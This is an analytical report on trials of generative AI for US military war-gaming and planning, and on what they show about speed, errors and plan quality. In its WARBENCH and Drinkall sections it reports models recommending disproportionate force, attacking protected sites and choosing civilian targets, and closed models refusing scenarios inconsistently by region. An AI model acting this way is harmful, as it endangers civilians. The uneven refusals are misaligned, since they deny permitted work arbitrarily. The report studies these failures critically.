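Wilcox co-wrote the issue paper on the May game and both later articles. The three pieces have different sets of authors and appeared in different places, but their accounts of the 2025 games all come from one small group at the College, whose members helped run the experiments and chose which moments to write about. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge the limits of this evidence, calling what they saw in the two July games "anecdotal and experiential".

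Barry, who co-wrote the issue paper, already had a low opinion of generative AI before the May game began. In the spring of 2025 he said on The Convergence, the podcast of an Army initiative that studies the future of war, "I don't see a Gen AI solution for anything." His alternative was a war-gaming system that used a GPT-4 model but followed his own method, which he called deterministic constraint processing and which was supposed to remove the random variation from the model's answers. He also said that generative AI remembers little more than 11 or 20 words. That figure was far too low for the models of the time, since GPT-4o could take in tens of thousands of words at once.

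Two Army analysts played two games on Barry's system in a morning and liked it. They learned the rules from about five pages of instructions, whereas their last large war game had required five working days of training. But the system had inconsistencies. The players read in the opening text that the war had begun and the Pacific was burning, so they attacked, but the simulated Chinese opponent then treated them as having fired the first shot. Barry nevertheless claimed that his method had eliminated hallucination, the invention of false content.

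In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* (2025), Barry and Wilcox argued more broadly that the Army should prefer deterministic or hybrid systems to purely generative ones. They said a hybrid system could work out a brigade's travel time and fuel in seconds, a job that takes a talented planner several hours. This view made them likely to look for calculation failures in Donovan, but Jensen and Tadross, who had the opposite interest, had already acknowledged trouble with distances and counting. The finding about calculation therefore has support from both sides. The findings about Taiwan and the thirty lost minutes have no such independent support.

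Other members of the College's faculty gave a more favourable account. Spahr and colleagues, who used language models in the Pacific Strategy game, called the results "universally positive", though they too were judging an exercise they had designed. They also began with Ask Sage, a government-supplied tool, but it kept freezing and losing information, so they switched to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on the instructors' own subscriptions. These were unclassified commercial services, and the faculty worried that the games might reveal how American officers think. In Pacific Strategy, the faculty read and edited the model's reports before the students saw them, whereas on 18 July a team under pressure took a plan directly from the model.

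Even Scale AI, the vendor, considers this sort of evidence thin. *Agentic Warfare*, its 2026 policy paper, cites the War College's experiments as an early sign of both the abilities and the risks of such systems. It also describes American experiments with AI in war games as fragmented and "weakly instrumented", meaning that they record too little of what happens. It recommends that every major war game that uses AI compare staffs with and without the tools. The company wants the armed forces to adopt its products much faster, and it would benefit from a surge of new trials. The proposal is still right, because such a comparison could have settled most of the doubts about the July games.

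Some of the findings will also go out of date sooner than others. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and several generations of models have followed. Wilcox and Metcalf concede that the technology has already moved on, so Donovan's errors in 2025 are weak evidence about a system an officer might use now. The behaviour of the 18 July team may stay relevant for longer. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but its plans will look at least as convincing, and a tired team may check them less.

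### The game planned for 2026

In December 2025, Wilcox and Pfaff announced that the College's Center for Strategic Leadership would lead a strategic-level game for the new Western Hemisphere Command in the spring of 2026. The game was meant both to help the new headquarters prepare to defend the homeland and to set standards for evaluating generative AI systems. Those standards would have addressed the main weakness of the 2025 games, which had no agreed measure of whether Donovan was helping.

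The Army set up the command in December 2025 by merging US Army North, the College's partner in the May game, with US Army South and Forces Command, according to Military Times' *US ‘economic supremacy’ key in the Western Hemisphere* (2026). The College's *AY 2026–27 Annual Estimate* (2026), published in June, mentions the merger and treats the Army's role in homeland defence as a subject that needs more work.

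No public report of the game had appeared by October 2026, and public sources do not show whether it took place. The nearest events on record are two others. Bukowski (2026), in *Gen. Guillot delivers the keynote at the U.S. Army War College*, describes a symposium on homeland defence held at the College on 17 February. Patoka (2026), in *USAWHC exercises new structure during PANAMAX 2026*, describes an August exercise on protecting the Panama Canal, the first in which the command used its new four-star structure. Patoka mentions neither the College nor generative AI.

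The College also hosted its first symposium on war games in military education, from 11 to 13 August 2026. Nicholas Murray, who proposed and sponsored the event, describes it in Small Wars Journal's *The First US Army War College Wargaming & Professional Military Education Symposium* (2026). He does not mention the Western Hemisphere game, but he reports that a whole panel discussed how to tell whether a war game assesses students' military judgment, and he considers evaluation one of the field's hardest open problems.

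The Western Hemisphere game may have been held in secret. The May 2025 game was also classified, but the College posted its issue paper on it within about ten weeks.

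## Which parts of planning do the models get wrong, and why?

Language models tend to make planning mistakes when the answer should come from a calculation, a map or an exact record, because they answer by predicting likely text. Officers still found such mistakes in 2026. Three captains on the staff of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie) described them for the Modern War Institute after a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, apparently the one in April 2026. Their AI tools gave travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, mixed up unit designations, inverted phase lines and made up names for control measures, the lines and areas a staff draws on a map to coordinate units.

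The brigade's section chiefs caught these errors. The captains do not name the tools or count the errors, so their account shows that the errors persisted but not how common they were.

### A column of 200 vehicles

Suppose 200 vehicles have to drive 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, with 10 vehicles on each kilometre of road. The column is 200 ÷ 10 = 20 kilometres long. The first vehicle arrives after 60 ÷ 30 = 2 hours. The last vehicle is 20 kilometres behind it, which takes 20 ÷ 30 of an hour, so it passes every point on the road 40 minutes later. If the first vehicle leaves at 06:00 and there is a bridge halfway, the movement table looks like this:

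| Point | First vehicle | Last vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 06:00 | 06:40 |
| Bridge, 30 km | 07:00 | 07:40 |
| Destination, 60 km | 08:00 | 08:40 |

A second column cannot use the bridge until 07:40.

A model that only predicts text may fill in this table without dividing 20 by 30. It handles numbers as fragments of text and chooses each fragment of the answer by how likely it is to come next. It will probably get the two hours right, because sums like 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour are common in its training text. The last vehicle's arrival time is harder to predict this way, since most writing about travel times concerns a single vehicle. The model might list "the column" as arriving at 08:00 and then schedule a second column to cross the bridge at 07:15. The table would look normal, but the two columns would meet at the bridge. This 40-minute error would be within the range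 that the captains reported, although they do not explain what caused their errors.

Models do better when they write out the steps, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which they predict the next one. But an error in the length of the march column would still make every time listed in the table's right-hand column wrong.

If the model can call a calculator, it only has to write a short request giving 200 vehicles, 10 vehicles per kilometre, 60 kilometres and 30 kilometres an hour. A program does the arithmetic and returns the times, and the model puts them in a table. The model can still get one of those four numbers wrong. If the order specifies 20 vehicles per kilometre, the column is only 10 kilometres long and the last vehicle arrives at 08:20, but a calculator given 10 per kilometre would still return 08:40. An officer can check four inputs much faster than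 a whole table, though.

Wilcox and Pfaff conclude that an AI assistant must perform the calculations if it is to produce movement tables. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that language models would need other tools for logistics, such as route planning and stock control. Both arguments are based on how the software works. To measure the benefit, the same staff would have to prepare movement tables with and without a tool that does the calculations.

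The Fort Polk errors suggest that wrong travel times were still a problem in 2026, but a rotation with unnamed tools is not a controlled retest, and the captains do not say whether their tools could call a calculator. Donovan's failure in May 2025 is similarly limited as evidence, because it shows what happens when a model estimates an answer and tells us little about a newer model that uses a program to calculate it.

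### Distances without a map

The example gave the distance as 60 kilometres. A staff would have to measure it on a map, which a language model that has only text cannot do. The model has learned about places from sentences, such as one that puts a village north of a river and another that describes a road running east from the village. With each added place, the model has more relations to keep consistent and no drawing to check them against.

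One example is the order of phase lines, which are named lines across an area of operations that units use to report progress or to halt. Their order depends on where they lie on the ground, so a model that has only their names can get it wrong in a paragraph that is still easy to read.

Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters in June 2026 that his staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). However, his three captains write that the plans officer never asked the tools for a course of action, which they describe as the correct division of work under Army doctrine, not a failure of the software. Bell's remark is therefore a commander's judgment rather than a trial result, and the inverted phase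 lines are better evidence for his claim about space.

Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, found a related problem with AIP, Palantir's commercial AI platform. They studied the course-of-action step of battalion planning, which the U.S. government had invited small firms to automate in 2024. The researchers defined what the tool had to do, fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on manuals and other military documents, and tested it on tactical scenarios written by senior military professionals.

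The tool showed potential to produce effective plans for specific scenarios, but it had trouble interpreting data, was difficult to integrate with other systems, and gave inconsistent outputs. Schroder and colleagues single out its weak handling of graphics. This is a serious gap at battalion level, where much of a plan is drawn on a map. They recommend more training on military material and better use of visual data. Better use of visual data seems more promising to me than more training alone, since this model had already been trained on the manuals.

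The brigade's errors are the most recent sign that the models' spatial weakness persists, though that exercise also didn't count errors. A route planner or terrain program can measure the distance and pass it to the model as text, and the model can then use the result as it would use a calculator's.

### Lost facts and invented ones

A language model does not itself keep a record of a conversation, so the software sends it the earlier messages again with each new one. When they no longer fit in the context window, the software has to cut or summarise them. If planners establish on Monday that a port can unload two ships at a time, and Thursday's summary omits this, the model may write a plan that unloads four at a time. A larger window delays the problem, but the model can still fail to use a fact inside the window when it sits among hundreds of pages.

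Splitting the work among several agents can lose facts in the same way. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a mission analysis system on Palantir's Vantage platform that used models equivalent to GPT-4.1. One agent combined the work of the others into a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for judging plans. Another turned the results into a briefing without direct access to the original scenario, so it could not have restored a fact that an earlier agent had left out, such as a bridge's load limit.

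The usual fix is stored memory, in which software saves important facts outside the model and adds them to later prompts. Someone still has to decide which facts matter and delete those that have changed, or the prompts will keep including a port's old capacity after the enemy has bombed it. Staffs already keep a list of facts and assumptions, which could serve as this memory if an officer keeps it up to date. The War College's finding about memory dates from May 2025, and many newer models accept much more text, so the finding needs to be retested in a game that lasts several days.

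Models invent details for a different reason. They generate likely text, and control measures follow naming conventions, so a model can easily produce a name that fits the pattern but does not appear in the division's order. Retrieval gives the model the real names but does not force it to use them.

A simple program could use fixed rules to compare every unit and phase line in a draft with the list in the division's order and reject any name not on it. COA-GPT used a strict version of this approach by allowing only two commands for a known set of units. The three captains want a single authoritative version of each product, version control and a named officer to validate each type of document. A name check takes little effort, but it will not detect a real phase line in the wrong place.

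Broader rules are harder to write. Modern War Institute's *AI's Not to Reason Why* describes the expert systems of earlier decades, which followed rules written by people. No set of rules could describe the world completely, and this limitation contributed to a collapse of interest in AI in the 1990s. Fixed rules therefore suit vehicle spacing, load limits and lists of names better than they suit an enemy's intentions.

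### Different answers to the same question

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Each pick affects those that follow, so a different word in the first paragraph can lead to a different plan.

Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo at the time, gave Johansson and Riihonen different answers on different days. When they asked which military documents it could usefully summarise, it listed manuals, reports and briefings. When they repeated the conversation on another day, it added field exercises, after-action reviews and virtual-reality simulations. The extra suggestions were harmless, but similar variation in a list of tasks for a battalion would be harmful. Schroder and colleagues also found inconsistent outputs, even after fine-tuning. Both studies date from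 2025, and neither measures how much the answers of 2026 models vary.

Developers can reduce the variation by having the software always pick the most likely fragment. This makes the output more repeatable but no more accurate, because a model whose most likely arrival time is wrong will keep giving that wrong time. A staff can also run the same question several times and examine the differences. Disagreement about travel times is a warning, but differences between courses of action may be useful because the staff wants plans that differ.

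### Barry's "deterministic" war game

William Barry made a commercial model imitate a hybrid system in the games that two Army analysts tried in 2025, and he says the method removes this variation. But no separate software applies the rules, so the language model has to follow them by itself.

On The Convergence, he cited about 240,000 data points and more than 15,000 attempts to falsify the theory behind the method. He did not explain the method in enough detail for another researcher to repeat it. The public demonstration lasted less than a working day, and Barry had made both games in the 24 hours before it.

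In the second game, analyst Kate Kilgore requested an operation, and the system gave it a 75 to 85% chance of success. The system then required a roll between 75 and 85 for the operation to succeed. If the roll runs from 1 to 100, only 11 numbers meet that requirement, which reduces the chance of success to 11%. Kilgore noticed that a roll should have counted as a success, and the players replaced the dice procedure. A few lines of ordinary code would have applied the rule correctly every time.

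Barry also credited his method with the system's ability to recall the first moves at the end of the game. But he estimated that the record of the game was about 2,500 words long, which fits in GPT-4's context window without any special method. A fair test would run the same moves many times through ordinary GPT-4 and through Barry's version, and count how often each breaks the rules.

Barry and Wilcox treat the method as a substitute, and their Modern War Institute article urges the Army to invest in true hybrid systems. The dice error is better evidence for that recommendation than for Barry's game.

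### WARBENCH: the law, missing reports and contradictory ones

A plan can have a correct movement table and still be unlawful or reckless. *WARBENCH* tests nine named models for this and publishes their scores. Its researchers wrote 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. In January and February 2026, they gave the scenarios to three closed commercial models, three large open ones and three small ones that can run on a laptop.

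Each plan received up to ten points for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the researchers converted this score to a scale from 0 to 1. Legal compliance is the share of legally constrained decisions in which the model's recommendation was lawful. Five of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out steps before answering.

| Model | Legal compliance | With reasoning mode | Scenarios refused |
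|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | no such mode | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | no such mode | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | no such mode | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | no such mode | 1.5% |

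Without reasoning mode, even the best model broke the law in about one decision in twelve. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27%. Models that failed to mention a legal limit were more likely to break it, which may explain why writing out the steps helped. As a simple fix, the researchers suggest instructing the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends a plan.

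Refusals did not reliably reflect legal judgment. The closed models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario from the post-Soviet region, even though the violence was similar.

The small models matter because a headquarters that loses its connection may have nothing else to run. Compressing them to fit weaker hardware made them worse. Storing Llama-3.2-3B's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. The small models also missed a five-second time limit in most cases, but that limit matters little to a staff with 24 hours to plan.

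The researchers then removed sentences from the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictory reports lowered its score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the tactical information conflicted. Models often picked one report and ignored the other. When details of terrain and civilians were missing, they often resorted to comparing troop numbers, and did not become more cautious or ask for clarification.

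Some of this decline is little evidence of a flaw in the models, because no planner can identify every priority target if the sentences that mention them are gone. WARBENCH gives no scores for officers working from the same damaged reports. Its published sample prompt also instructs the model to draft a detailed plan, which discourages it from asking a question first. Choosing one conflicting report over another is more worrying, because a staff needs to know that its sources disagree.

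Scores were also lower in cities than in open country. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.94 to 0.80, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.85 to 0.64. The urban scenarios were different battles, with more civilians and protected buildings, so the difference does not measure how well a model understands terrain.

Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, using checklists that military lawyers had designed. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five models that used the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% without them. That agreement is high enough to separate the large models from the small ones, but not to settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 is really more lawful than GPT-5.4 Pro.

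An earlier test with a different design found similar problems. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such choices per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The two tests are too different to show whether models improved between them, but in both, the legal risk depended heavily on the model.

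### Can a model handle the unprecedented?

Barry, Wilcox and Metcalf believe that giving models calculators and better memory would not fix a deeper weakness. They distinguish induction, which extends past observations to new cases, from abduction, which they define as deciding in the face of the unknown. In their view, generative models can only perform induction because they learn from existing text, while war keeps producing situations without precedent. Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. They conclude that models cannot help with the most important command decisions, and that no amount of prompting will change this.

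The claim that language models lack abduction depends on the definition of the word. Abduction usually means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, as when an intelligence officer sees bridging equipment near a river and suspects a crossing. Language models can make inferences of this kind. If abduction instead means handling unprecedented situations, then saying that models lack it only repeats the conclusion that they cannot handle such situations.

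Training on existing text limits the material a model starts with, but the model can still produce new plans by combining that material in ways that nobody has written down. No navy has had to defend a harbour against 3,000 unmanned fishing boats, yet a model can draft a plan from what it has learned about harbours, nets and small boats, although the plan may be bad. Developers also train many models by rewarding correct solutions, so these models learn from more than imitating text.

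The claim that models suppress novelty is more plausible in a weaker form. Training makes common answers more likely, so a model's first suggestion will often be conventional. Staffs can partly correct for this by asking for many different ideas. A War on the Rocks article about the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College reports that models were most clearly valuable in divergent thinking, when planners widen the range of ideas before choosing. This counts against the stronger claim, although an idea that is new to a group of students may already be familiar to others.

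The Taiwan omission is a poor example of a model failing on an unprecedented situation, because Donovan had plenty of published writing to draw on that connects Chinese pressure on the United States with Taiwan. Officers also learn from earlier wars, so if Freedman is right that those wars contain no useful pattern, experience should help a commander less than Wilcox and Metcalf suppose.

Mathematics is a harder test of whether models can produce anything new. AI systems can write proofs that other software checks step by step. If such a proof settles an open problem, the system cannot have copied the answer from its training text, which did not contain one.

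Trial and error suits mathematics much better than war. In mathematics, the rules are complete, a checker can reject a bad proof at once, and a model can fail thousands of times with little harm. A commander has incomplete information and an enemy who adapts, and may get only one attempt. Wilcox and Metcalf are right that running many simulations does not remove this difficulty, since a simulation built on bad data gives misleading results. A checked proof of an open problem would therefore be evidence that models can produce new ideas, but not that they can tell which new idea will work in a war.

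WARBENCH does not answer that question either, because all its scenarios come from past conflicts. A direct test would use a weapon or political event that appeared after the models' training data ended. Officers and models would receive the same reports, and judges would score the plans without knowing which came from officers and which from models.

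## Do staffs plan faster or better with these tools?

In the 2025 and 2026 trials that timed the work, officers with AI tools drafted plans or played war-game turns much faster than officers without them. Nobody has yet shown that their finished plans were better. The main trials were at two American staff colleges and in an Air Force programme. Most of the evidence comes from the people who built or sponsored the tools.

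A trial can measure four things. Speed is the time from receiving a problem to having a plan fit to issue, including the time spent checking it. The number of options is a count of plans, or of turns in a war game. Plan quality is how well the plan would work against an enemy who resists. Understanding is whether the officers can explain the plan and change it without the tool. A tool can improve one of these and harm another. The brigade bound for the river line could get ten plans in a minute that all send tanks over a bridge too weak for them. It could also get one excellent plan that nobody on the staff can adjust once the bridge is down.

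### Nine turns at Fort Leavenworth

On 12 November 2025, two staff groups of 16 student officers each war-gamed their own plans with an AI agent at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas. The groups included international officers. Two instructors, Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, and four of the students described the day in the Small Wars Journal article *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*.

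The agent was a language model on the Army's Vantage platform, with a context window of 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), or a little under 100,000 words. Its builders loaded it with the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of the odds that a missile destroys its target. Because the model was weak in geography, they laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map. Staff sections entered each unit's position, task and purpose in a fixed-format spreadsheet. According to DVIDS, the builders needed little more than a week, and students and faculty received two hours of instruction in writing prompts and overruling the output.

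The groups had spent three days planning for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific that had to break an enemy's defensive network and reopen access by sea. In the war game, they submitted their moves, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers questioned and corrected the answer, then started the next turn. Other student teams worked by hand, and the instructors compared the number of turns.

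The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, at about 20 minutes each. The teams working by hand completed one or two in the same period. Williams and Joyce call this a fivefold gain, but the baseline is uncertain. DVIDS puts the usual rate with dice at about two turns per exercise day, much slower than two turns in three hours. The nine turns are also a total for both groups. If the groups played separately, each completed four or five turns, and the gain was between twofold and fivefold. If they played one long game together, the nine turns were one team's output but took 32 officers to produce.

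Williams and Joyce also count the nine turns as equal to 900 played by hand, because the groups repeated the random draws within each turn many times. Repeating the draws shows how much luck could change the result of one set of moves. Neither the staff nor the enemy makes a new decision between draws, so the repeats are not extra turns.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of experienced theater-level headquarters, and the students with the agent found 40% more risks and branches (prepared alternatives, such as using a second port) than the teams without it. Williams and Joyce do not say who the observers were, whether they knew which plans came from the AI groups, or whether they graded the other teams' plans. They also do not explain how the risks were counted. A staff that receives a page of findings after every turn will compile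 a longer list, but some of the extra items may be trivial.

The most useful result came in the sixth turn, when the agent reported a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply officers had missed. A team that stops after two turns might never get far enough to run out of fuel, so this is a plausible example of extra turns improving a plan. It would be more convincing if it included a logistician's own calculation.

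The officers also had to correct the agent repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality where the model had underestimated the enemy's missile salvoes, changed optimistic loss figures, stopped supply units from moving without orders, and re-entered the context when the model reached its limit. Their checking sessions lasted 60 to 90 seconds. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so they could have checked only selected points in a session unless they had read the text beforehand or divided it between them.

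These groups had other advantages besides the agent. They included some of its builders, who were unusually keen, and the standard spreadsheet and map grid might also have sped up a game played by hand. Williams and Joyce say the day led to deeper learning but report no test of this. Regina Ebell, one of the student builders, told DVIDS that she learned to refine a question over several prompts instead of accepting the first answer. That skill is useful with the tool, but a student can have it without knowing the plan well.

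### A test of prompts

Thad Weist, another instructor at the college, and two students had a language model umpire a staff's war game of two candidate plans. The model was comparable to GPT-4.1, with a context window of a million tokens. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026, describes the test. The team had no group working without the model and instead compared two ways of writing the prompt, measuring whether the staff found the outcome realistic.

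For the first plan, a detailed prompt listed every friendly action, and the results kept favouring the friendly side. For the other plan, two agents ran in parallel, one with a detailed prompt and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the short prompt's results far more realistic. Weist and the students think the detail had restricted the model's reasoning, but a prompt full of friendly actions may instead bias a model towards friendly success.

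In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model left the battalion at 75% of its strength and cut the enemy to 40%, which the staff thought too good to be true. Asked for its reasons, the model cited the air support, attack helicopters and artillery, all of them fully available. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support:

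| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The numbers move in the right direction, and the reruns showed the staff that they had assumed, without noticing, that the supporting fire would achieve little. This is the clearest gain in understanding reported in any of these trials. But Weist and the students go too far when they call it proof that the model's first answer was sound. The same model produced all four figures, so they show that it was consistent, not that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength.

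The measure is also flawed. The staff preferred the short prompt because it seemed more realistic to them, but Weist and the students themselves report that the staff misjudged what was realistic in the third turn.

### When Marine students chose to use a model

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College in the 2024–25 academic year. Chapa taught there and Cantu was a student. A small number of students used a tool that could run different language models as they worked through the joint planning process, which closely resembles the Army's seven-step process. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and the vendor's record of how often people used the tool, and they had no control group.

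Students used the model most in mission analysis and less as planning went on. They also used it more outside their own field. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when the exercise gave him a different role, such as supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, and those who asked the model often found its answers redundant. Many started out enthusiastic but became frustrated when they could not get useful output. In small groups, they often asked one another instead.

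Fewer students used the tool in the later steps, but those who did rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that students who kept using the tool got better results. But the average rating could also have risen simply because dissatisfied students stopped using it. If five students rate the answers 2 out of 5 and another five rate them 4, the average is 3. If the first five stop using the tool, the average rises to 4 even though no answer has improved.

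The ratings are also weak because students working outside their own field cannot easily judge whether an answer is right. Chapa and Cantu did not measure speed or the quality of plans, and they write that flawless plans were never the test of success. Their evidence is useful for deciding where to offer a tool, but it cannot show whether the tool helped.

### The Air Force sprints

The Air Force has come closest to comparing how people perform with and without the tools. At its two-week Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas, companies and a military team write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Their decisions take minutes, so the sprints resemble a brigade managing its current fight more than a theater army planning.

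The figures in the table come from official statements. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers DASH 1, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) covers DASH 2, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers DASH 3. Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs wrote the first and third.

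| Sprint | Task | People alone | People with tools, or tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and allowed, from striking a target to resupplying a unit | No figures published | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | No figures in the statement | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options, accuracy on a par with people's |
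| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate plans for a battle | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable and tactically valid | Under one minute, 97% viable and valid for the best tool |

The Air Force has published little about what kind of AI the tools used. For DASH 1, Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes AI agents built on the Transformational Model, an Air Force scheme that breaks command into separate decisions. Raft, one of the companies, combined agents with language models, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. The tools in all three sprints are officially called "microservices", meaning small programs that each do one job, which could be anything from language models to ordinary optimisation software. After DASH 3, Colonel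 John Ohlund, who directs the programme, warned that language models can invent content, so some of the tools probably used them. But generative AI may have contributed nothing to the best tool's 97%.

In DASH 1, American and Canadian crews played one scenario without tools and then a similar one with them. This allows a direct comparison, but it favours the tools because the crews always used them second, after practising on the first scenario. Having half the crews start with the tools would have removed that advantage.

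In DASH 2, crews with AI tools competed against crews without them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials say a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 options are unusable, and someone has to find them. DefenseScoop reports that the tools could rank their recommendations, but this saves time only if the ranking is accurate.

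Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, gave more modest numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled the machine producing ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but said the machine's plans were not all viable. He gave the example of a tool choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud.

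Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution about DASH 3 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the American, Canadian and British operators under stress, with unfamiliar problems and an hour to work. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of background material, with unclassified approximations in place of real performance data. The company behind the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software, and the operators might also have done better with tidier material.

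The headline comparison is between the best of several tools and the people's overall result. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, the number of plans it graded or the graders' criteria. The 97% is also for plans as the machine produced them, although the sprints are meant to be about people and machines working together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The published figures don't include how long it took to finish them, which a commander would want to know. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

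In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one task. After a week with the tool, it could complete five or six in the same time. During that week the team also gained practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had a chance to change the software on their advice. The operators were therefore evaluating tools they had helped shape. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was still under way, and offered only "initial trends".

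*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) is the newest account. It describes a sprint whose organisers ran baseline trials and trials with companies' tools, and used software to measure both in real time. The organisers also moved towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to real planning but much harder to grade. They have not released any figures on speed or quality.

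### Why more turns do not make a better plan

The trials measured very different things:

| Trial | Speed | Number of options | Plan quality | Staff's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Leavenworth war game, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, as turns | Observers' opinions and an unexplained count of risks | Claimed, no test reported |
| Prompt experiment, published February 2026 | No | No | The staff's sense of realism | One good example |
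| Marine Corps exercises, 2024–25 | No | No | Users' ratings of answers, not of plans | No |
| DASH 1 | Yes | Yes | Valid solutions and errors | No |
| DASH 2 | Yes | Yes | Accuracy of recommendations | No |
| DASH 3 | Yes | No count published | Share of viable plans | No |

An extra turn improves a plan only if it exposes a real flaw and the staff then fixes it. If the agent's tables overstate how many incoming missiles a ship can shoot down, a staff that plays nine turns repeats the error in each one. The error also grows, because each turn starts from the losses and positions of the one before. The staff ends the day more confident in a plan that would fail. A slower team that spends an hour arguing over a single turn might ask where the tables came from.

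Extra options are also of limited use, because a commander carries out only one plan. Another option helps only if it is better than the rest and somebody can recognise that in time.

Gallitelli warns more generally against trusting what is easy to count. He retells a story, which he calls apocryphal, about Pentagon officials who in 1967 fed a computer every quantity they could find, from ships to ammunition, and asked when the United States would win in Vietnam. The computer answered, "You won in 1965." None of the quantities measured the enemy's determination.

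Gallitelli fears that numbers like COA-GPT's simulator scores create an illusion of objectivity and control, leading commanders to underestimate whatever cannot be quantified. The same risk applies to turns per day and seconds per plan. He still considers force ratios and similar calculations indispensable for deciding how large a force a task needs, as long as nobody treats them as predictions. He also sees a crucial advantage in software that can generate dozens of plans where a staff has time for two or three, though by his own reasoning he should be warier of that count too.

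A good reply to Gallitelli is that armies rarely measure unaided staffs. Critics can list the machine's mistakes because somebody wrote them down, but they tend to imagine the old method at its best. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the operators' own plans were viable, which is uncomfortable even with all of Ohlund's caveats. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the sprints, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a new capability has to be measured against something before anyone can know that it is beneficial.

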